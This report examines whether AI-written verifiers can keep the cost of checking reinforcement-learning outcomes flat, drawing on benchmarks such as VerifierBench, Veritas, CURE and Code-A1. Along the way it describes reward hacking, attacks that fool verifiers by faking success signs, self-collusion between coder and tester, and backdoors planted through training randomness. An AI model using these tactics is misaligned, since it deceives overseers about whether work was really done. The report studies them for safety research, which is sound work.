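# Whether AI-built verifiers can keep the cost of checking outcomes flat as policies grow stronger

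## Training on outcomes and the cost of checking them

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by having it attempt tasks and rewarding the successful attempts. Developers of large language models now use it heavily for mathematics, programming and other work where a computer can check the result. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and whatever accepts or rejects its work is called the *verifier*. The verifier may be a set of tests, a proof checker or a second model acting as judge. Because the policy learns to produce what the verifier accepts, the quality of the checking limits the quality of the training.

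Good verifiers take effort to build, and harder tasks need better ones. One proposal is to have AI models build the verifiers, in the hope that checking gets cheaper or better as fast as the policies improve. Whether this can work depends on how the cost of checking changes as policies grow stronger. "Stronger" here means more capable at a given kind of task, not able to complete longer tasks.

### How the training works

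The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a small coding example in which the task is to write a function, fib(n), that returns the nth number in the Fibonacci series (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). The verifier runs the function and checks that fib(0) returns 0, fib(1) returns 1 and fib(10) returns 55. The reward is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the policy writes eight attempts and two pass. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used update rule, scores each attempt relative to its group by subtracting the group's average reward (0.25) from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.43). The passing attempts score about +1.73 and the failing ones about −0.58. The training program then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the text of the passing attempts more likely and the text of the failing ones less likely.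 If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that methods in this family all maximize the expected reward, E[R(τ)], where τ is an attempt drawn from the policy and R(τ) is the reward it earns. The developer's intent enters that expression only through R.

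### False accepts, false rejects and reward hacking

One of the two passing functions might simply return 55 if n is 10 and return n otherwise. It passes all three tests but is wrong for almost every other number. This is a *false accept*, a wrong outcome that the verifier passes. A *false reject* is a correct outcome that the verifier fails. For example, if the policy writes a correct function but names it "fibonacci", the tests cannot find "fib" and the attempt fails. The update rule cannot distinguish these errors from correct passes and failures, so the one-line function gets the same +1.73 as a real solution.

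The harm from a verifier's errors depends on whether the policy can learn to cause them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains that random errors multiply the learning signal by 1 − a − b, where a is the false accept rate and b is the false reject rate. With 10% false accepts and 20% false rejects, the policy should learn at about 70% of the normal rate. Some policies can tolerate many random errors. In one experiment in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a competition mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when they flipped 30%.

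Errors that the policy can trigger are much worse. In a controlled arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi also describe, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The policy learned to use the word, and only 0.6% of its final answers were correct, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. The policy did not adopt a similar trigger that worked only half the time, because it earned too little reward compared with solving the problem.

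The "python" case is an example of *reward hacking*, which means earning the verifier's reward without doing the intended task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, treats reward hacking as a special kind of false accept. An ordinary false accept occurs when the tests happen to cover too little, whereas in a hack the policy exploits the gap, for example by finding the official fix for a software bug online and pasting it in.

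Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in training. A verifier has to compress everything the developer cares about into a score, so it gives the same score to some outcomes that differ in quality. This hardly matters early on, since most of what passes is good. Further training pushes the policy towards unusual outputs that the verifier's builders never considered, where the score and the real quality diverge. Even objective verifiers such as unit tests and answer checkers have this problem, because they check only the result and not how the policy got it. A stronger policy can explore more of these unusual outputs, which is one reason the Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as policies improve.

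### Where the alignment tax goes

An *alignment tax* is what a developer gives up, in money, time or capability, to make a system behave as intended. According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax* page, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to accept the tax and finding ways to reduce it.

Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, divides the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is the loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. The development tax covers researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay in deploying the model. Leike measures the performance tax in extra computing, so the tax is 100% if the aligned model must write two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model. Leike roughly guessed that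 the development tax for InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained on human feedback, was between 5% and 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on.

Training on outcomes can seem to avoid these problems, because it rewards finished, correct work, which is also what customers pay for. The evidence is mixed on whether it carries a performance tax. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, by Cho, Song and colleagues, reports that training on checkable rewards preserves a model's safety guardrails, while other kinds of fine-tuning erode them. The position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that the method does carry a tax, which is one of three reasons reported gains are often too high.

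Even if the performance tax were zero, someone would still have to write the tests, run the judges and investigate suspicious passes to make sure the verifier accepts an output only when the policy has done the job. Training on outcomes therefore keeps the alignment tax but moves part of it into checking.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a firm whose AI agent puts some weight on a proxy score, such as passing visible tests, instead of on what the firm needs. The owner can buy verification, such as hidden tests, at an intensity s. The weight on the proxy is proportional to e^(−s), and the cost of verification is proportional to s². Under those assumptions, cutting the weight to a quarter costs four times as much as halving it, and cutting it to an eighth costs nine times as much as halving it. The cost curve is an assumption that no one has measured, but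 it reflects the worry that each further step towards a trustworthy outcome costs more than the last.

### The relative checking cost

Whether AI-built verifiers can hold this tax steady is easier to discuss with a formula. The *relative checking cost* is the cost of checking one outcome, at fixed error rates, divided by the cost of producing it:

**relative checking cost = (F/N + v + h) / g**

- F is the cost of building the verifier, or of repairing it after someone finds a hole.
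- N is the number of outcomes it judges before the next repair.
- v is the running cost of the verifier per outcome.
- h is the cost of human checking per outcome.
- g is the cost of producing one outcome.

The cost is *flat* if this ratio does not rise as the policy gets stronger.

The cost of checking counts as flat here only if error rates stay fixed, because anyone can cut the cost by letting more bad work through. If the ratio stays the same while false accepts double, the cost is not flat in this sense. Buck Shlegeris, who researches ways of controlling untrusted AI systems, argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that most oversight is a trade between quality and cost. People could understand almost any single action of an AI system if they spent long enough on it, but they cannot do that for every action. They therefore set a budget for each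 action, and the budget determines how subtle a fault they will catch.

Suppose a verifier costs $100 to build and judges 10,000 outcomes before it needs repair, which comes to $0.01 per outcome. Running it costs $0.02 per outcome, and human spot checks cost another $0.05, so checking costs $0.08 in total. If producing each outcome costs $0.50, checking costs 16% as much as production. If a stronger policy finds flaws in the verifier faster, so that it needs a $100 repair every 1,000 outcomes, repairs cost $0.10 per outcome. Checking then costs $0.17, or 34% as much as production.

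| Case | F | N | g | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | $100 | 10,000 | $0.50 | 16% |
| Stronger policy, ten times as many repairs | $100 | 1,000 | $0.50 | 34% |
| The same, but each repair costs a tenth as much | $10 | 1,000 | $0.50 | 16% |
| Original repair rate, but outcomes cost half as much to produce | $100 | 10,000 | $0.25 | 32% |

Advocates of AI-built verifiers hope for the third row, where holes appear faster but models fix them more cheaply. The fourth row shows that if a better policy does the same work for half the price, the ratio doubles even though the verifier is no worse. Human checking accounts for 10 of the original 16 percentage points, and these would remain even if the machine verifier were free and perfect. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats this human share as the economic bottleneck.

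Real figures for v vary widely. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) priced several model judges on the same set of medical questions. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $133.20 per 1,000 tasks, while Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, cost $0.45. In the invented example, the expensive judge would bring the ratio to about 39% and the cheap one to about 12%. Policies trained with the small judge scored on average only one point below those trained with the best judge in each setting. However, the researchers did not train any policy with Opus as the judge, and their policies had at most 8 billion parameters. The result shows that a cheap judge can be enough for a weak policy, but not whether the same judge would be enough for a much stronger one.

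The total cost of checking depends as much on how often checks run as on what each one costs. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, models that fix software through a long series of actions. When the agent wrote three candidates for every action and judged them itself, the total cost rose to 3.35 times that of the unchecked agent, with no gain in solved tasks. A small trained verifier that triggered alternatives at only 3.4% of the steps raised the share of solved tasks from 75.5% to 77.2% and added 9% to the cost. Neither figure isolates the cost of checking, because much of the extra expense in both cases came from writing alternatives, and the 9% counts the small verifier's own running cost as zero. Checking can also add to costs by making other hardware wait. In the theorem-proving experiments in *RLVP* (2026), expensive graphics processors sat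 nearly idle while an ordinary processor checked each proof step.

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes an encouraging figure for F. An automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 hackable coding tasks for $3.60 in total, or about $0.40 per repaired task.

A high ratio may be affordable if it stays flat as policies grow stronger. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* considers AI systems that do alignment research for each new generation of models. If the research would cost 1% of the new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax raises that to only 11%. Leike adds that this works only if the tax stays roughly flat, because taxes compound if the next generation's is much higher than the current one's.

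### The argument for a flat cost

The argument has four premises, and each acts on a different part of the formula.

1. Checking is easier than solving, so v and h are small compared with g.
2. The models that solve hard tasks can also build verifiers for them, so F falls as models improve.
3. Repairs accumulate. A hole that someone closes for one policy stays closed for the next, so N does not keep shrinking.
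4. One verifier serves many outcomes, so each outcome carries only a small share of F.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a July 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, comes close to the first and fourth premises. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable to the extent that people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passed or failed. Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. Checking a program by reading it is tedious, but once someone has written thorough tests, checking any number of programs is quick. In the formula, this work raises F and lowers v and h.

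### Is checking easier than solving?

Leike defends the first premise in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, from December 2022. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that a large class of problems have solutions that are easy to check and hard to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they could never play at that level. Employers judge their staff's work in a small fraction of the time it takes to do. Leike's best example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, where writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet two committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. That is respectable for about one hundredth of the effort, but it is far from a low, fixed error rate, and agreement between reviewers does not show that they are right.

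*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the pattern to search, since a solver has to look through a vast space of possibilities while a checker looks at only one candidate. *The Future of Facts* (2026) adds a reason specific to language models. Checking a fact usually means choosing between a few words, such as "true" and "false", while producing one means writing a whole sequence, and the model can go wrong at each step.

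Both Leike and Wei list exceptions. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet proposed in one sentence would take years to test. Leike's exceptions bear more directly on AI. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. An AI system could plant a backdoor in another model just by controlling the random numbers used to train that model, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it. If code might be dangerous to run and the reviewer can only read it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

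John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking a solution is not, in general, easier than finding one. The appeal to P and NP supports the claim only for problems whose solutions are easy to check, because NP by definition contains only those problems. Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Anyone can write such a program, but no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

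One commenter on the post replies that whoever asks for the work can refuse unclear cases. Someone who wants a tall pile of sand and gets a borderline one can ask for a taller pile, and someone who gets a program that may or may not halt can send it back. Others say the solver should have to supply a proof along with the answer, which removes several of the post's counterexamples. For instance, it is hard to tell whether a large number is the product of exactly two primes, but easy if the person who multiplied them supplies the primes.

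Wentworth answers that the trouble comes from adversaries. A reviewer who must catch every fault has to consider every way the work could be wrong, while an adversary needs to find only one that the reviewer will overlook. Wentworth says reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers may miss things. The first commenter replies that a security hole is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, and that AI systems can point it out. Leike makes the same case in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*: judging whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding it. A third participant objects that confirming bugs, however many, never shows that none remain. Nobody in the thread really answers this. Wentworth considered the disagreement deep, and *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) names the ease of verification as the main difference between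 Christiano's view of AI and Wentworth's.

I-know-it-when-I-see-it checking is not enough for training on outcomes, because training pushes the policy to find whatever passes, even if the policy has no intent to deceive. A commenter on another of Leike's essays, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, says that evaluation is not easier than generation "when Goodhart is the main problem to begin with". Sending unclear work back does help, but a verifier that refuses everything doubtful will also refuse a lot of correct work, which the comparison at fixed error rates does not allow. The first premise seems right for ordinary work and for work that comes with its own evidence, but it is doubtful for work that a strong policy has optimized to pass. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* goes further and says that the old intuition is already reversing for coding agents, with plausible solutions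 now easy to produce and harder to verify.

### The other premises

The second premise does not follow from the first, although people often conflate them. Writing a verifier is a form of solving, even though using one is only checking. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes this point about models that list every acceptable answer to a question in advance. This requires them to recall answers rather than recognize them, and they leave some out with no sign of the omission. So the same asymmetry that makes a model a good judge makes it a worse author of verifiers. Leike's more recent view is consistent with this. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike reports little progress in supervising hard tasks that lack a clear standard of success, despite much of a year's research on them, and better results in areas where researchers had found something to measure.

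Regular maintenance is not enough to satisfy the third premise, because the ratio stays flat only if repairs become rarer or cheaper as policies improve. Leike accepted in 2022 that any metric is useful only for a while before researchers need a better one, and the Qwen Team describes a similar cycle in which each improved verifier guides the policy until it too stops being useful. The cost could rise under either account. Wang and colleagues also warn that, over repeated rounds, the policy and verifier can settle on shared blind spots.

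The fourth premise is the safest, at least when the same test suite or proof checker can check thousands of attempts. But it depends on the third premise, since N includes only the outcomes before the next repair.

Two objections could undermine the whole argument. The first is that a verifier weaker than the policy may miss faults the policy can produce, and making it strong enough to catch them may cost as much as the policy. The second is that a verifier as strong as the policy may collude with it, passing bad work because its incentives or goals are aligned with the policy's.

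## Tests written by models

A test suite is the simplest kind of verifier a model can build. Each test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) names two properties that a useful suite needs. Soundness means that a reference solution (a known correct answer) passes, and discrimination means that plausible wrong solutions fail. A lack of soundness causes false rejects, and poor discrimination causes false accepts.

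### From task text to reward

The Fibonacci task from the previous section can illustrate how an automated pipeline builds such a suite.

1. The pipeline gives a model the task text, which asks for the function fib(n).
2. The model writes candidate tests, for example fib(5) = 5, fib(7) = 13 and fib(12) = 143.
3. The pipeline runs a reference solution on the same inputs. The reference returns 144 for fib(12), so the third test is wrong, and the pipeline either discards it or corrects the expected output.
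4. The pipeline runs a known faulty version, such as the function that returns 55 if n is 10 and n otherwise. It passes the first test by luck, because the fifth Fibonacci number happens to be 5, but it fails the other two. The pipeline keeps those two.
5. During training, the policy's programs run against the surviving tests and earn a reward if they pass.

Faulty programs can come from a policy's failed attempts or from *mutation*, in which a tool makes small changes to correct code, such as replacing "<" with "≤". *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) groups tests by which faulty programs they catch, so the final suite covers different kinds of mistakes.

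A single reference solution may not expose every bad test. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) runs generated tests on many solutions known to be correct. On one problem, the tests removed a large group of false accepts and failed almost no correct programs. On another, they caught a wrong program only by using inputs so heavy that most correct programs ran out of time. On two more, they used inputs that the task did not allow. If many supposedly correct programs fail, either the tests are wrong or the programs share a bug.

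The reward rule affects how much harm a wrong test does. If a program must pass every test, one wrong test gives all correct programs a reward of 0. The *Robust Code RL* method instead rewards the share of tests passed, so a correct program still gets 0.9 when one test in ten is wrong. The drawback is that partly wrong programs also get some reward.

A test suite with holes accepts the same wrong programs every time, so its errors are not random. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found that the share of rewarded false accepts was 43.8 percentage points higher on tasks with leaky suites than on tasks with clean ones. An audit that needed few resources predicted much of this difference before training. Using a far larger suite removed the inflated scores but added little capability at the experiment's scale.

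Running new tests also takes computing time. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict, without running anything, whether a new test will work, cover more code and catch more planted faults. Using the model saves computing time but adds another fallible verifier to the pipeline. Its average F1 score was 0.69, where 1 is perfect.

### VerifierBench

Steps 3 and 4 are impossible if nobody has a reference solution or a faulty version. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write verifiers in that situation. An AI agent received the instructions and environment a solver would get, and wrote a program that returns PASS or FAIL for any attempt at the task.

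The benchmark has 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks for agents. In 95 tasks the verifier checks calls to software tools, in 80 it mainly checks the state that an agent leaves behind, such as a changed customer order, and in 47 it checks a code change. The researchers ran each verifier on hidden cases, 4,993 in total. These were 222 reference solutions, 1,344 valid variants, 2,629 ordinary errors and 798 attempts to fool the verifier, for example by faking a sign of success.

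The researchers also had to screen the existing verifiers. They dropped 45 of their initial 267 tasks because the original verifiers or answer keys had defects. In 35 of those 45, the original verifier counted skipped tests as passes.

The main score adds the percentage of correct work accepted to the percentage of wrong work rejected and subtracts 100. A verifier that always gives the same answer scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The score is the factor 1 − a − b from the previous section, as a percentage. Here are 11 of the 19 models, all run in the same *harness*, the software that manages an agent's model calls and tools.

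| Model writing the verifiers | Correct work accepted | Attacks accepted | Wrong work rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 7.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 13.5% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 13.4% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 0.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.6% | 9.9% | 85.1% | 46.6 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 57.6% | 13.6% | 82.6% | 40.2 |
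| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 13.2% | 83.3% | 35.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.5% | 4.6% | 82.7% | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 9.7% | 87.1% | 22.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 4.0% | 82.5% | 14.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 3.7% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

Every model was better at rejecting wrong work than at accepting correct work. The gap was widest on the state tasks, where the models' verifiers accepted 27.7% of correct work on average, compared with 79.2% on the tool-call tasks.

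In the task-by-task records of nine models, verifiers that rejected every case of their task produced 87.9–96.0% of all false rejects. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6-astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected every case.

If a verifier rejects everything, a policy in training learns nothing from the task, but it does not learn a hack either. A developer who used such verifiers would lose about a third of the tasks. Running the verifier once on a reference solution would expose the problem, but without a reference solution, the developer can't distinguish a broken verifier from a task that is too hard for the policy.

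Yin and colleagues read the code of 16 faulty verifiers to find out why they rejected correct work. In each case, the agent had added a condition that was not in the task. In a banking task, one verifier had a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless query, so it rejected all nine correct attempts. In a retail task, a verifier identified office items by keywords and missed "Headphones". The agents had tested their verifiers, but in eight of the 16 cases no correct solution passed during testing. In the other eight, the agent tried only solutions that its mistaken condition allowed. The researchers picked these cases to explain failures, so they do not show how common each cause is.

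False accepts were rarer, but on tool-call tasks the verifiers that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote still accepted 31.1% of the attacks, and GPT-6-astra's accepted 17.1%. A policy in training can learn to repeat an attack that works, so these errors could do disproportionate damage.

### Veritas

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, built a harness specifically for writing verifiers. It also works without a reference solution, and it never sees the attempts that the verifier will judge. The pipeline has four stages:

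1. Packaging turns the task into a container with the materials the agent may see.
2. An agent writes the verifier inside that environment.
3. A probe checks that the verifier works. On some benchmarks it also tries an attempt known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state. If the verifier crashes or passes the wrong attempt, the agent gets one chance to repair it.
4. The pipeline delivers the verifier, and separate code scores it later.

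Veritas gives the agent three extra aids. The first is a list of the evidence the verifier will be able to see. It comes with an instruction to trust the final state over the conversation, because an agent being checked can write that it cancelled a booking without doing so. The second is a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations, which covers requirements the task text doesn't state. The third is nine principles for writing verifiers, for example that each check should be as loose as possible while still separating correct outcomes from incorrect ones.

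The researchers measured agreement with the benchmarks' official verifiers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. They counted a missing verdict as wrong. The four benchmarks cover customer-service conversations (τ²-bench), software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and scientific computing (TB-Science).

| Model in Veritas | τ²-bench | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench | TB-Science |
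|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.787 | 0.720 | 0.465 | 0.548 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.546 | 0.554 | 0.680 | 0.712 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.496 | 0.519 | 0.533 | 0.217 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | too few delivered | 0.692 | 0.277 | 0.423 |

With GLM-5.2, Veritas beat the best of the seven general-purpose harnesses by 0.03 to 0.08 on each of the four benchmarks. The researchers designed Veritas using the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks, so the other two benchmarks are the fairer test.

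Veritas also errs mainly by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench with GLM-5.2, its verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, but they rejected 97% of the attempts that did nothing and 89% of those with missing steps or damaged output. Extra information lowered agreement when the agent lacked the writing principles. Without them, agreement on τ²-bench fell from 0.787 to 0.250, below the plain harness's 0.563, because the agent added more checks and rejected more correct attempts.

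The official verifiers tend instead to be too lenient. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, 36 of 106 official verifiers gave full marks to a correct patch even after one block of its changes was removed. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tried to screen out such faults before scoring. Where they missed one, a generated verifier that correctly rejected a faulty patch was counted as wrong, so the agreement figures may be somewhat too low.

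On τ²-bench, writing verifiers for 58 tasks took 97.0 million prompt tokens, most of them cached, and 2.5 million output tokens, or about 43,000 output tokens per verifier. If one verifier judges 1,000 attempts, writing it takes only 43 output tokens per attempt. This supports the premise that one verifier can check many outcomes with little compute for each, but the low token count doesn't help if the verifier rejects all 1,000 attempts.

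### Do stronger models write better verifiers?

Newer models generally score higher on VerifierBench. Scores rose from 22.2 for GPT-5.1 to 46.6 for GPT-5.5 and 62.1 for GPT-6-astra, from 35.2 for Kimi K2.6 to 53.4 for Kimi K3, and from 14.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 35.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. This is evidence for the second premise of the argument for a flat cost, that models able to solve harder tasks can also build verifiers for them.

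However, most of the improvement came from accepting more correct work. Kimi K3's verifiers also accepted more attacks, 13.4% compared with 4.6% for its predecessor's, and the Gemini models show a similar rise. This is partly because a weak model's verifiers reject nearly everything, including attacks. Still, if the cost of checking has to stay flat at fixed error rates, a verifier that accepts more correct work and more attacks is not clearly better. VerifierBench also uses the same attacks for every model, whereas a stronger policy would produce stronger attacks.

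The harness can matter as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 54.0 to 66.2 when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. GPT-5.6-sol's score fell from 52.9 to 26.2 when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's harness. In Veritas, GPT-5.6-sol did worse than Qwen3.7-Plus on Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, although it had scored higher on VerifierBench.

Raising GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort from low to high hardly helped, changing its score by +0.5 points in one harness and −1.3 in another. On state and code tasks, the agent at high effort usually used up its 20 allowed test executions, often before writing a first version of the verifier.

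Automated improvement of the Veritas harness also stalled early. A loop tried 32 rounds of edits, some proposed by a model and some by the researchers, and kept four. Only two of the four affected the benchmarks in the table, and both came in the first four rounds.

### Training the solver and the tester together

The obvious next step after finding flaws in model-written tests is to train models to write better ones. The tester can improve alongside the policy, so that the tests get harder as the policy gets stronger.

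Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CURE, in which one model writes both programs and the unit tests that check them. It writes 16 of each per problem, and every program runs against every test. A program earns a point for each ground-truth test it passes. If all the correct programs pass a generated test, that test earns a point for each wrong program it catches. If any correct program fails the test, it instead loses a point for each wrong program that passes.

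The reward comes from a formula for how well a set of tests can rank a correct program above a wrong one:

**μ = p(1 − q) − (1 − p)r**

Here p is the share of generated tests that are correct, q is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and r is the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. If μ is above 0, adding tests makes the ranking more and more reliable. The number of tests needed for a given guarantee is then proportional to 1/μ².

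The researchers also tried a simpler reward that gave credit for any test that all correct programs pass. It encouraged easy tests, with q at 42.2% and r at 14.7%, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under the full reward. If half the tests were correct in both cases, μ would be 0.216 under the simpler reward and 0.272 under the full one, so the simpler reward would require about 1.6 times as many tests.

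CURE needs ground-truth tests during training to determine which programs are correct, but it does not need reference solutions. Once trained, the tester can work without ground-truth tests. A 4-billion-parameter CURE model wrote the tests for training a 14-billion-parameter model, which improved about as much as it did with ground-truth tests.

The same small tester also helped stronger models choose the best of 16 attempts. Its tests beat GPT-4o-mini's own by 5.5 points on average, but GPT-4.1-mini's by only 1.8. The stronger coder gained less, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

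### Code-A1

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, train one model to write code and another to write tests. The coder's reward is higher when its programs pass the tests, and the tester's is higher when they fail. Both start from the same Qwen2.5-Coder model, a small open model for programming, and the tester first learns the test format from examples.

In each training step, the coder writes eight programs for a question. For each program, the tester reads the question and the code, looks for weaknesses, and writes eight suites of five tests. The pipeline then runs every test input through a reference solution. It discards tests that crash or repeat an earlier one. If the tester predicted the wrong output, the pipeline substitutes the reference's output and keeps the test.

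Tests that a program fails go into the *Mistake Book*, a store of past failures for each question. Each test has a counter that rises when a program fails it and falls when one passes it. The test leaves the store when its counter reaches zero. The coder must keep passing these old tests as well as the new ones, so it is less likely to lose an earlier fix.

If the Mistake Book has entries for a question, the rewards are:

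**coder's reward = ½(H + N)**

**tester's reward = αV + (1 − α) × ½(H − N + 1)**

- H is the share of old tests from the Mistake Book that the program passes.
- N is the share of new tests that it passes.
- V is the share of the tester's tests that are valid, with the correct expected output.
- α sets the balance between valid tests and hard ones, and is 0.5 in the main experiments.

If there are no old tests yet, the coder's reward is N, and 1 − N replaces the last part of the tester's.

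Suppose a program passes 80% of the old tests and 40% of the new ones, and 80% of the new tests are valid. The coder earns 0.60 and the tester 0.75. If all the new tests had been valid and the program had passed them all, the coder would have earned 0.90 and the tester 0.70. The tester therefore earns slightly more by writing harder tests.

The researchers trained models of three sizes on 9,688 hard questions and averaged the results over three coding benchmarks. The self-play baseline uses one model for both jobs.

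| Training method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Human-written tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| Self-play | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 came first at every size, but its lead over human-written tests was only 0.72 points at 1.5B, 1.01 at 3B and 0.35 at 7B. Differences this small could be partly due to chance. The tests labelled human-written may also not all be written by people, because the questions come from KodCode, whose creators describe it as a synthetic dataset.

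In one example, the task was to find all unique sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The coder's program passed the human-written tests, but it could return the same set more than once. After training, the tester wrote lists such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the bug.

However, Code-A1 writes 64 test suites for every eight programs, while self-play writes eight suites and runs all the programs against them. If a suite takes about as much compute to write as a program, Code-A1 uses eight times as much compute to write tests as to write programs. A fixed suite takes less compute and worked almost as well. With a fixed suite of tests from the trained 1.5B tester, a new coder reached 56.75, 0.20 below the full method. At this size, then, most of the benefit did not require a tester that kept adapting to the policy.

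### Self-collusion

Wang, Yan and colleagues separated the two models to prevent *self-collusion*, in which one model that writes both the code and the tests gains by writing easy tests. In the example above, the two rewards add up to 1.35 with hard tests. With easy tests, they add up to 1.60, because the coder gains much more than the tester loses. A single model that collected both rewards would therefore earn more by writing easy tests, especially if it could see the code and choose tests that it was sure to pass.

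The strength of this incentive depends on the training method. If the update rule compares each test suite only with other suites and excludes the coder's reward, writing easy tests brings no direct gain.

*Code-A1* argues that self-collusion would happen, citing earlier research on reward tampering, but does not measure it. Its self-play baseline hid the code from the tester to avoid the problem, so none of its experiments could have shown self-collusion in the form the paper describes, where a single model sees its own code while writing tests. CURE's model also wrote its tests from the task description alone.

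An ablation in *Code-A1* helps separate the effect of using two models from the effect of showing the tester the code. When the researchers kept two models but hid the code from the tester, the 1.5B coder averaged 55.00, below the 55.88 of self-play. Separate models did not help by themselves, and the gain appeared only when the tester could see the code. Separation may make it safe to show the tester the code, but *Code-A1* did not test this.

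Easy tests can appear without any collusion. When the researchers set α to 1, so that the tester was rewarded only for valid tests, it came to write trivial ones and the coder's rewards became inflated, even though the two models were separate. CURE's simpler reward had a similar effect. In both experiments, this happened because the tester was not rewarded for catching faults. Opposed rewards fix that, but separate models could still collude in other ways.

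### Tasks without a reference solution

Code-A1 can replace human-written tests, but it still needs a reference solution for every training question. It relies heavily on the reference to correct the tester's wrong predictions, so those errors do little harm. On a separate benchmark for writing tests, the trained 7B tester had a test accuracy of only 36.8%, up from 27.7% before training.

In another ablation, the 1.5B tester supplied only the inputs, and the reference supplied all the expected outputs. The coder still averaged 56.59, higher than with human-written tests. So the tester mainly contributes a good choice of inputs, while the reference determines what is correct. The paper lists this dependence on the reference as a limitation.

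Reference solutions exist only for tasks that a person or model has already solved. This is a serious restriction if the cost of checking is to stay flat as policies grow stronger, because tasks that only the newest policy can solve have no reference.

*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) includes examples from ALGO, a method in which a model writes a brute-force program to serve as the reference solution. This suits puzzles where a slow solution is easy to write and the hard part is making it fast. It is less useful where even a slow solution is complicated.

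Agreement between programs and tests can also substitute for ground truth. In *ZeroCoder*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model as coder and tester without any ground truth. They ran every program against every test and used a selection rule to look for a group of programs and tests that agreed with each other. The coder earns a reward for programs in that group. The tester earns a reward if a program from the group passes its test, and more if the test catches mutated versions of that program. The extra reward is necessary because a test that always passes, such as "assert True", would earn the first reward.

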